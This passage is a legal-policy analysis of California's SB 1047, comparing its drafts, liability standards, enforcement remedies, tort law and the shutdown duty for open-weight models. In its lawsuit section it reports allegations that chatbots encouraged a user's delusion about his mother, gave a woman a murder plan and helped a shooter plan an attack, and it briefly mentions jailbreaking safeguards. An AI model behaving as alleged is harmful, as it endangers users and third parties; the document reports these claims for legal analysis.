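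The coalition's alert nevertheless described the bill as if it imposed strict liability. It compared AI developers to engine makers who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with their engines, and who were "automatically liable" if somebody did, even when the engine had no defect. The coalition published the alert on 23 August, four days after the text with the reasonable-care standard came out, and quoted the words "reasonable care" elsewhere in it.

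### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a company trains a covered model using $150 million of computing power. Nobody modifies the model, and the company offers it only through its own website. An attacker gets the model to write precise instructions for a cyberattack on California's power grid and uses them to do $600 million of damage. The attacker could not have found the instructions in public sources or carried out the attack without them. The damage is therefore a critical harm that the model materially enabled. Whether the company is liable depends on what it did beforehand.

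**The company tested carefully.** Before release, it hired specialists in grid security to try to get such instructions out of the model. It blocked the methods they found, monitored accounts for suspicious use, followed its protocol and kept proper records. The attacker succeeded with a technique no one had thought of before.

All four considerations favour the company. If it also complied with its other duties, the Attorney General has no violation to sue over, and the company owes nothing under SB 1047 for the $600 million of damage. It must still report the incident. The state could argue that the model was in fact too dangerous to release, but it would have to persuade a court to disregard what anyone could have known at the time.

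The timing of the attack could change this result. *My takes on SB 1047* describes a case where a developer tests its model thoroughly, but a breakthrough several years later lets people use it to build a weapon. The post concludes that the developer would not be liable, because it could not have anticipated the breakthrough. But the bill required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year. If the attacker's technique had been public for 18 months and the developer had done nothing about it, its early tests would have been a much weaker defence.

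**The company did no testing.** It broke the duty to assess the model before putting it on its website, and almost certainly the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards. The Attorney General would still have to connect these failures to the damage, presumably by showing that competent tests would have revealed the problem and that an available safeguard would have stopped the attacker.

If the state shows this, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 10% of $150 million, or $15 million. Compensation comes on top and could in principle cover the full $600 million in damage, 40 times the penalty. Punitive damages would require more than missing tests, such as malice, which in California can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. It would therefore matter a great deal whether managers had ignored warnings.

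The bill did not explain how to count violations. If a court found four separate breaches and treated the last three as "subsequent" violations, the maximum penalties would be 10% plus three times 30%, or the entire $150 million. But "subsequent" more naturally refers to something the company does later, so $15 million is the better estimate for a single release.

If an ordinary person could have found the same instructions on a public website, the attack would not count as a critical harm, and even the careless company would probably avoid the penalty because its missing tests made no difference. If an employee instead told the Attorney General about the missing tests before any attack, there would be no damage to compensate, and no penalty unless the situation already amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The state could still ask a court to suspend the service until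 the company had tested the model, but on the Brookings reading it would have to wait until an attack was imminent.

### Was "liable for misuse" a fair description?

The criticism was partly fair. A developer could have had to pay for a crime someone else chose to commit, and the amount could have been enormous. Section 22603 required developers to anticipate misuse and guard against it, so the drafters intended this liability. Ng's warning in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that builders were "potentially liable" therefore also holds for the final text.

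The description leaves out fault, though. Li's sentence and the coalition's engine comparison both suggest that misuse alone would have made the developer liable. Under the enrolled bill, the developer would also have had to break a rule, so the careful company in the grid example would most likely have owed nothing. More accurately, developers would have been liable for violations that allowed someone else to do harm.

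Critics had a stronger case when they complained of uncertainty. No court had decided what reasonable care means when a company tests an AI model for catastrophic misuse, and a developer that followed the four considerations could still have been sued. The first ruling might well have come after a disaster, from a judge or jury who knew the outcome. A company that hosts its own model can reduce this uncertainty by monitoring users and adding safeguards as new attacks appear. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for downloaded copies, but the bill would have held it to the same standard.

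## Did earlier drafts come closer to what LeCun described?

Most of LeCun's known posts about SB 1047 date from June and July 2024, when the bill was harsher on developers than the version the legislature finally passed. Under the earlier version, the state could have fined a company before any harm occurred, and an executive who knowingly certified something false could have faced a criminal charge. Some of the spring wording was harsher still, but amendments had removed much of it by 5 June, around the time of his first posts.

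### The safety test in the spring drafts

The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required developers to consider whether they could make a "positive safety determination". They could do so if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that their model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to cause one of the bill's catastrophic harms and causing that harm would be significantly more difficult without a covered model.

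The developer also had to leave "a reasonable margin for safety" and allow for what others might do to the model after training. If outside experts could bring out a dangerous ability by fine-tuning the model, that ability counted, even if the original model never showed it.

The procedure had these steps:

1. Before training, the developer decided whether it could make the determination. It could do so by showing that the new model would be no more capable than one already considered safe.
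2. If it could, it certified its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and most of the bill's other duties fell away.
3. If it could not, it could still train the model, but only with security measures, a shutdown capability and a safety and security protocol in place, and only if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
4. After training, it tested the model and could make the determination then. If it still could not, it needed safeguards before release and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

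On 16 April the determination became the "limited duty exemption", and by June the text said that a developer "may" claim it. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to test a model before they could train it. This was wrong, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model under safeguards. But staff of the Assembly privacy committee did agree, in their analysis for the 18 June hearing, that assessing a model before it existed was confusing. They recommended abolishing the exemption, and Wiener accepted, according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

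That removed a burden few developers had to take on, along with some useful protection. Under the April text, a developer that made an honest mistake about its model still counted as compliant on that point if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. After that, a mistaken determination protected the developer unless it had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A problem counted as reasonably foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had already identified it by the time of release. The enrolled bill's reasonable-care standard gave developers no rule that definite.

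### Did developers have to guarantee that a model was safe?

Opponents often said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe, and Brookings collected such claims in its review of the debate. Researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible". But by the time their letter appeared, the bill required only reasonable assurance. The California Legislature's print of 5 June defined the term: "'Reasonable assurance' does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

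The bill therefore did not require a guarantee, and opponents who said that it did were wrong. But the definition sets only an upper limit on the confidence required, without specifying whether 80% or 99% would be enough. The California Legislature's June analysis, which strongly favoured the bill, described the original developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had fine-tuned. Since the committee's own staff used that word, it is hard to attribute every such description to bad faith.

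A better version of the objection rests on the difference between reasonable assurance, which concerns how confident a developer can be in the result, and reasonable care, which concerns how the developer behaves. Suppose a company runs every test that experts know of, but the tests are too crude to show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company has probably taken reasonable care in its testing, but it may not be able to give reasonable assurance. Under the June wording, its safety protocol would then have fallen short even though the company was not at fault. How often this would have happened depends on how good the tests were, and Brookings accepted that methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities were still developing.

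The earlier phrase, "reasonably exclude the possibility", was probably stricter, although the word "reasonably" kept it well short of requiring certainty. Excluding a possibility takes more than being fairly confident that something is not so, and the April text had no definition to soften the phrase. The same draft used "reasonable assurance" in a separate requirement about what the safety protocol had to achieve. Courts usually presume that different phrases in one law mean different things, so a judge might well have read "reasonably exclude" as more demanding.

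The April text was also stricter about safeguards. If a developer relied on them, its protocol had to give reasonable assurance that they would be sufficient "to prevent critical harms". By 5 June, the safeguards had to prevent only an "unreasonable risk" of such harms. The word "guarantee" was therefore an exaggeration in April too, but a smaller one than in July or August.

### Perjury

By March, the bill included a criminal penalty for false certificates. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), its analysis of the 20 March text, says that a developer had to certify a positive safety determination "under penalty of perjury". In the body of the 8 April text, the phrase applied only to the determination made before training. By 5 June, it also applied to the certificate that followed testing and to the yearly certificate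 of compliance, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign.

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false" in his 1 July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and he was right. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an executive who certified in good faith that a model was safe would not have committed perjury if that turned out to be wrong.

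Wiener's reply to a16z was weaker. The firm had written that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", which he called misleading. But perjury is a crime, and the official digest printed with the June text described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". He fairly complained that the firm had left out how narrow the offence was and had implied that start-ups were at risk.

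The certificates also covered matters of judgement, such as the risk that a company's protocol would fail to prevent harm. Honest engineers could disagree about that risk, so a knowing lie would have been hard to prove. Brookings noted that critics worried about an ambitious prosecutor, but added that prosecutors seldom charge perjury and win convictions even less often. LeCun's known posts do not mention prison or perjury.

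### The Frontier Model Division

The Division would have been part of the state's Department of Technology. It would have reviewed the certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, issued safety guidance and charged developers fees to cover its costs. The drafts gave it no power to prosecute or sue anyone, though one critic quoted by Brookings claimed that it had "police powers" to jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research.

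The April text required a developer without a safety determination to "implement all covered guidance". This included any relevant guidance the Division issued, industry best practices, and practices that experts in universities and non-profit organisations generally recognised. Some of these practices could have been expensive or conflicted with one another, but a company that skipped one would have broken the law. The June amendments required developers only to "consider" guidance. LeCun's objection to the state regulating a basic technology applies better to the earlier wording, under which officials could have directly influenced how companies built their models.

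### Some of the June amendments made the bill stricter

It is tempting to assume that every round of amendments weakened the bill. The committee's staff described their June changes as ones that would "clarify and strengthen" it, and several did:

- Earlier drafts told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff thought this might mean only that a developer had to try its best not to, so the new text said that a developer "shall not" release one.
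- The new definition of critical harm covered harm that a model "caused or enabled". It dropped the condition that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model, and replaced it with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The word "materially" came later.
- From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model.

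The California Legislature's analysis explains the second change with the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The old condition might have excluded this case because the robot's maker could have picked up a knife instead. But the new wording, read literally, might have counted even a small contribution by a model. On that point, the 20 June text came closer than the spring drafts to making developers answer for whatever people did with their models.

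The third change is in some tension with Wiener's letter to Y Combinator and a16z, in which he wrote that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government" to release a model. That was literally true, because the auditor would not have been a government body. But the Division would have accredited the auditors, and from 2028 no developer could have released a covered model without an auditor's approval. In the enrolled bill, the audit was annual and no longer a condition of release.

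### Could the state sue before anyone was harmed?

In the same letter, Wiener contrasted the bill with ordinary law, under which anyone a model injures can sue. He wrote that SB 1047 allowed only the Attorney General to sue, and "if and only if" the developer failed to test its model or take steps to reduce catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

Brookings gives a different account, in which the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm until the August amendments. The text supports Brookings on this. Under section 22606 in the California Legislature's 5 June print, the Attorney General could bring a case after finding that someone "is violating this chapter". Some of the remedies then required harm, and others did not:

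| Remedy | 8 April | 5 June | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on a developer | No harm needed | No harm needed, but only for violations from 2026 | Harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Death, injury, theft, damage to property, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | No harm needed under the bill |
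| Order to shut a model down | No harm needed | No harm needed, except for violations before 2026 | Not named, but possible as "other relief" |

None of the three versions required a catastrophe for any of these remedies. Even for an injunction, the June text required only an injury to one person or damage to one person's property. Wiener's sentence also left out other grounds for a suit, since the chapter had rules on pricing and computing clusters as well as safety tests.

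The version of the bill in print on 1 July was dated 20 June. The committee's analysis reprints the bill's amended sections but omits section 22606, which suggests that the June wording stayed as it was. The analysis also lists "restructuring the enforcement scheme" among the things Wiener had promised to work on later with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. LegiPlex, which tracks legislation, dates the Judiciary Committee's vote to 2 July and the resulting text to 3 July, so that committee's changes could not have made the letter accurate when Wiener sent it. The July text also does not seem to have required harm before a fine, since accounts of the August amendments treat that condition as new.

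The mistake may have come from the official summaries. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis that injunctions, damages and shutdown orders were available only if harm had happened or the public faced an imminent danger. The Assembly committee repeated this in June. It also described the fine as a share of development costs, although the 5 June text had changed this to the cost of computing power, so its staff had probably copied an old summary. A reader of either document could easily have concluded that no case could begin before harm. But both describe the fine separately, without that condition, and neither mentions a catastrophe. Wiener was correcting other people's errors about his bill, and this error made the bill look milder than it was.

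The April text was the harshest on enforcement. It required the Attorney General to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, which left no room to settle a minor breach with a warning. By 5 June, the bill's wording had changed from "shall" sue to "may" sue. The April text also set the fine at up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, which is more than 10% of the computing cost alone.

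The careless company in the power-grid example spent $150 million on computing power and tested nothing. If an employee had reported it in 2026, before any attack and with no sign that one was coming, the June text would have let the state seek a fine of up to $15 million but not an ordinary injunction. After the August amendments, the enrolled bill would have allowed the injunction but not the fine.

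Allowing fines before any harm occurs supports the general complaint that the bill exposed developers to legal risk even if their models never hurt anyone. It gives less support to LeCun's specific claim about open source. A company that publishes its weights can run tests and file certificates as easily as one that keeps them secret. Its special difficulty is that it cannot control what happens to the copies, and whether a lawsuit can come before harm has little effect on that.

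### The August amendments

**Limits on fines before harm.** Brookings reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for this change. In a July letter to Wiener, Anthropic had argued for holding companies responsible when they cause a catastrophe, with much less enforcement beforehand. Brookings considered the change the most significant amendment to the bill and thought it greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. That overstates the loss, since injunctions became easier to get. The change did not address anything in LeCun's known posts.

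No single critic was responsible for the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. Brookings thought that false claims about guarantees had probably played a role, and expected the change to bring less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty. Most of the factors that courts would weigh were not new, because drafts since April had required the Division to propose jury instructions based on a very similar list. The new standard addressed Ng's complaint in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that no builder could ensure a model's safety. LeCun had shared Ng's general view of the bill, but had not objected to the old standard himself.

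Y Combinator, a16z and the business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had all complained about criminal liability. The enrolled text removed the risk of perjury by replacing the sworn certificate with a signed statement of compliance. Lying in that statement could still have led to civil liability under existing law. Because perjury convictions are so rare, Brookings doubted that the change would make much difference.

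The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which Anthropic's letter had also requested. Developers would now send statements of compliance to the Attorney General, and the Government Operations Agency would write the regulations and guidance. The Board of Frontier Models, which the June text had created with five members to supervise the Division, remained but now had nine members. These changes partly addressed the complaint about a new regulator, but the state could still change the computing threshold and the bill still regulated models instead of their uses, so LeCun's basic objection still applied.

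The June text set a computing threshold for fine-tuned models but no minimum cost, so a16z's complaint that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" was literally true of that draft, though Brookings called it a misreading. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was still far beyond most start-ups, at about $30 million if 10^18 operations cost a dollar. The $10 million minimum added later would have mattered mainly if computing became much cheaper. It gave start-ups some further protection from becoming legally responsible as developers, but LeCun's warning was that they would lose access to other companies' models.

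The final wording made clear that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled. Of the August changes, this was the closest to an objection LeCun had backed, Li's warning about a "kill switch".

The press gave Anthropic most of the credit for the amendments. Crouse (2024) named the company in the headline *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Anthropic sold access to models that it kept on its own servers, and it asked for changes to when the state could step in and which officials would do it. Neither change addressed Meta's problem with downloaded copies.

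## Did the bill add to the liability developers already had?

LeCun's warning about start-ups assumed that SB 1047 would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. Senator Wiener's main reply to this kind of criticism was that developers already were. In his July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he wrote that under tort law in most if not all states, anyone harmed could already sue a developer, large or small, whose model "causes or contributes to harm". He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" because only the Attorney General could sue, and only over the largest models.

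If Wiener was right, the bill would have given Meta little new reason to hold back its models. He was correct that victims could sue, but it was much less clear whether they would win, because in 2024 there was almost no case law on companies that build general-purpose AI models.

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is the most relevant tort. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan calls it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. California's general rule, in section 1714 of its Civil Code, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", as the California Legislature summarised it in an analysis of the bill.

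The law professor Bryan Choi explained how this might work for AI in a 2024 article for Lawfare (Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). The victim must show that each of these is more likely than not:

1. Duty: the developer was obliged to take care not to harm people like the victim.
2. Breach: it took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
3. Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between them is not too remote or unforeseeable.
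4. Damage: the victim suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates, usually bodily injury or damage to property.

When a stranger has used the model to commit a crime, even a careless developer might escape by disputing duty or causation.

The general rule on duty favours the victim, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). But people generally have no duty to stop others from doing harm. Choi lists exceptions to this limit, including one for a defendant who actively increased the danger. A victim would argue that a developer increases the danger by releasing a model that gives attackers new abilities.

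The developer would probably compare itself to a retailer, such as a car dealer. Courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid driving licences, although some buyers will predictably drive badly. Ramakrishnan quotes a legal treatise's reasoning that selling cars is an ordinary and accepted business, so judges should consider the policy consequences before letting juries decide such claims.

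The developer could argue that the crime was an intervening act that broke the causal link between its carelessness and the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts now tend to accept this argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. That makes it harder for AI companies to make, since many have publicly acknowledged that people could misuse their models. Choi thinks the argument is stronger if someone else retrained the model and it then behaved very differently.

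Foreseeability is a flexible idea, though. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for shootings the manufacturers could foresee, partly because the judges thought such liability would be bad policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could disagree about AI in the same way.

Even if the victim wins on both points, proving a breach may be hard. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that a developer that does all the standard testing and safety training is unlikely to be liable if someone then "jailbreaks" the model (gets around its safeguards) and uses it for a massive scam. This probably holds even if the company's engineers knew the safeguards were weak, because the victim has to identify a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury.

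In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng objects that no builder can rule out misuse. That point would also help a developer defend a negligence case, because it is not careless to leave out a safeguard that nobody has invented. The victim would then have to argue that a reasonable company would not have released the model at all.

### Andreessen Horowitz's answer

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener in a letter of 2 August, arguing that existing liability was limited because a contract between the developer and the user governs most software. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court rejected a homeowner's negligence claim over how his bank handled his requests to modify his mortgage. The court applied the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from suing for negligence over purely financial losses, especially when they have a contract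 with the defendant.

The rule would matter to a business that lost sales because its chatbot gave customers wrong prices, but it has little to do with most of the harms SB 1047 covers. People injured by a biological weapon have suffered more than a financial loss, and they never agreed to the developer's terms of service. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the duty of care does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it.

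The economic loss rule could still have mattered after an attack on infrastructure. A power cut closes many businesses without damaging their property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income lost because of a gas leak. If much of the $600 million of damage in the power-grid example were lost income, the victims probably could not recover that part in negligence, even from a careless developer. SB 1047 allowed the Attorney General to seek "monetary damages" without specifying whether they included such losses, so it might have added a great deal to developers' liability in this case. The firm did not make this argument in its section on civil liability.

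Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says software companies have rarely had to worry about tort law because software seldom causes physical harm directly and lawyers have struggled to say what a careful software developer would do. It calls this protection an "implicit liability wall." But no statute guarantees the protection, and the article warned that AI developers might soon lose it.

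Andreessen Horowitz was more accurate when it listed what the bill would add, including safety protocols, annual reviews, outside audits, penalties and injunctions. Most of these duties have no equivalent in negligence law, because it doesn't address carelessness that injures nobody. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The police can ticket the driver, but nobody can sue for negligence. SB 1047 would have worked more like traffic law, with rules for AI developers that applied even if nobody was injured.

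The firm's description of the bill's remedies as "well beyond existing tort law" is true of an injunction against a company that has not yet hurt anyone, but misleading about money. The bill capped its penalties at a share of computing costs, while damages for negligence have no such cap.

Both sides also described existing law in ways that weakened other parts of their case. Andreessen Horowitz argued elsewhere in its letter that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already prohibited biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish attackers but do not require developers to test anything. Wiener's account weakened the case for passing his bill because it implied that the bill added less to existing law.

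### What the bill would have added

| | Negligence law | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone with a qualifying injury | The Attorney General |
| Models | All | Covered models and their derivatives |
| Harms the developer must guard against | Foreseeable injury, mainly to people and property | Mostly critical harms |
| Action before any harm | No claim for negligence | Injunction possible |
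| Money | Damages | Damages, plus a capped penalty in some cases |

The table supports Wiener's claim that the bill's liability was narrower in most respects. But developers would have faced both kinds of liability, so this comparison does not show that the bill changed little. Section 22608 of the California Legislature's enrolled text made the new duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and preserved all existing rights and remedies. The bill could therefore only add to a developer's liability. This was ordinary drafting, and a similar clause appears in California Business and Professions Code *§ 22606* (2025), part of the state's later law on companion chatbots.

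SB 1047 would probably also have strengthened private lawsuits, although it gave victims no new right to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a defendant has broken a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. In the power-grid example, the owner of a damaged substation could have pointed out that the careless company had skipped tests that section 22603 required. Without the bill, the owner would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have done those tests. The published protocols and audit reports would also have been useful evidence.

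Obeying the law would not have protected developers to the same extent. Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

The bill would also have voided contract terms that waived liability for violating it, or that shifted that liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. If affiliated companies had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, and this would have hindered recovery, a court could have made the affiliates pay as well.

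How much liability the bill would have added depends largely on whether developers have a duty to victims of strangers' crimes, which is unsettled. Suppose a court finds that the careless company in the power-grid example had such a duty and could have foreseen the attack. The company might then owe hundreds of millions of dollars under existing law, and SB 1047's maximum penalty of $15 million would add comparatively little. If the court finds no such duty, the company would owe nothing in negligence, and the bill would have created nearly all of its liability. Wiener's reply therefore works well only in the first case.

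He also claimed that the bill offered "much more clarity" than existing law. It listed considerations for judging reasonable care, but the basic standard was the one courts already use. Choi notes that people have long tried and failed to agree on what "reasonable" software development means. He suggests that courts might do better to treat AI developers like doctors, who are liable only when they depart from an established practice in their field. The bill's comparison with other developers' protocols would have moved the law slightly toward that approach.

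The limits of liability are a better defence of the bill than the claim that it added little. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages deters it less when the possible harm exceeds its resources. Ramakrishnan adds that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a company's tests find a danger, a victim's lawyers may later use the results against it. He concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate for the most advanced AI and that governments urgently need to regulate in advance. SB 1047's testing and audit requirements addressed this problem, though they would also have produced more of the evidence that companies fear.

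### Motors, blenders and models

Ng made the more basic objection that the law should not make the builders of a general-purpose technology liable at all. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he compared an AI model to an electric motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that uses it is an application. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, Ng wrote, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. There might be fewer guided bombs, but the public would also lose dialysis machines. He added that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

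The law on component makers partly supports him. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer is generally not liable, in negligence or strict product liability, for harm done by another company's product. One reason was that manufacturers could hardly insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of everything their products might be used with. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern may be even stronger for AI models, which have far more possible uses than most components. In his example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis as a result. The university may be liable, but he doubts that any court would blame the original developer unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

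However, the court in *O'Neil* made exceptions where the defendant's own product contributed substantially to the harm, or where the defendant helped substantially to create the harmful combination. The maker of a motor that overheats and sets a kitchen on fire can't escape liability by saying that it sold only a component. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts have also recently allowed suits against companies that failed to install reasonably effective safeguards against misuse of their products. Existing law therefore does not exempt the makers of technologies from liability.

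The comparison also fails for the most dangerous uses of a model. A model that designs a pathogen or writes the code for an attack supplies much of the expertise the attacker lacked, whereas a motor works in much the same way whether it turns a blade or steers a bomb, and doesn't help anyone learn how to build the bomb. SB 1047 drew a distinction similar to the one in *O'Neil* by excluding damage by other software to which the model had not materially contributed.

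Ng's imaginary law, like the business coalition's engine comparison, leaves out whether the manufacturer was at fault. A law closer to SB 1047 would require manufacturers of a few extremely powerful motors to test whether people could easily turn them into weapons and, if so, to take reasonable precautions. Some manufacturers might still object, but such a law would not obviously stop companies from making blenders.

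Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should have no liability for enabling misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", and cites one of Ng's posts from June 2024 as an example of it. But he doesn't think developers should be liable whenever a model helps a criminal. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing the model, and thinks courts may need to limit the duty of care to protect such broadly useful abilities.

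Andreessen Horowitz made a related argument, that regulation of the tech industry normally begins when a company offers a product to consumers, leaving businesses free to research and develop beforehand. That fairly describes how most American software is regulated, and SB 1047 would have departed from it by imposing duties before training. But the law often treats dangerous activities differently. A company that stores explosives in a populated area can be strictly liable for an accident, whatever its customers planned to do with them. Ng and LeCun favoured regulating applications rather than technology, but American law does not follow that policy as a general principle.

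### Lawsuits since the veto

Since Newsom vetoed the bill, many people have sued AI developers under existing law, as Wiener said they could. Most of the known cases concern harm to users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her teenage son's dependence on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her main claims, including negligence and product liability. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. She also allowed a claim against Google for allegedly supplying a component of the app, its underlying language model. That decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that only applications can create liability.

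That ruling only allowed the claims to proceed. According to Ramakrishnan, the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether they had been negligent.

OpenAI has faced a larger group of suits. Ramakrishnan lists one filed in California in August 2025 and seven more filed there on one day that November. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

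State officials have not needed SB 1047 to sue either. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the attorneys general of eight states, not including California, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the accusations resembled earlier claims against Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

A 2025 California statute prevents defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, a defence Choi had already considered weak. Developers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content their users post, but Choi reported substantial doubts about whether it covers text that a model generates.

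These cases are only limited evidence for Wiener's argument. A user who sues over a chatbot's advice used the company's product directly, and no third party's crime came between the advice and the injury. The harms SB 1047 covered would mostly have fallen on people who had never used the model.

A few suits involve violence against other people. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in December 2025, alleges that a man killed his mother after ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was conspiring against him. Ramakrishnan thinks that when a chatbot behaves this badly, the victim's side will probably find enough evidence of negligence to get the case to a jury. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

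The clearest test of the argument between Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz is a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman whose husband died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The company has also invoked free speech. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

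SB 1047 would probably not have helped her, because an ordinary shooting was not among the catastrophes it covered. But the same questions of duty and foreseeability would arise if someone used a model to attack a power grid. A ruling for OpenAI on duty would suggest that victims of misuse have less recourse under existing law than Wiener implied, and that his bill would have added more. If her claim survives, his account of existing liability will look stronger. Either decision would be made under Florida law and would not bind California's courts.

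## Would the bill have stopped the release of open-weight models?

On 12 July 2024 LeCun predicted that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI". No draft banned open-weight models in general, but the enrolled bill prohibited the release of any covered model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Other provisions might have discouraged companies from publishing safer models. The most important were the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the rules on modified copies, and a clause on contracts that the legislature added after early June.

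### The shutdown duty

The bill's 8 April text required any developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and "person" included any individual or company. Read literally, the definition would have required a developer that published its weights to be able to stop the model on a stranger's laptop. No developer could have done this, because anyone who downloads a model can run it on a machine with no internet connection.

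The drafters may have meant only the developer's own computers, but they did not write that, and the wording stayed in the bill until 5 June. Later accounts tend to describe the bill in ways that do not fit the April wording. Brookings stated that the versions before 20 June had unambiguously required developer control, and Wiener wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that he believed the bill had never required shutdown of derivative models outside the original developer's control.

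Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, a developer had to be able to stop a model only on computers held by the original developer or by "a person that operates a computing cluster", which still included other companies' data centres. But a new exception left out any model obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated, so a developer that offered its weights to everybody on the same terms did not have to be able to stop the copies. MultiState described this as an answer to the worry that only closed models could meet the duty. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", which was fair, because the exception never used the words "open source", although the bill defined that term elsewhere.

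On 20 June the legislature replaced this with a shorter definition. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because developers could build the shutdown capability into hardware instead of the model itself. But "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. With the licence exception gone, a critic could argue that "a covered model" included one the developer had already published. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory also applies the control condition only to derivatives.

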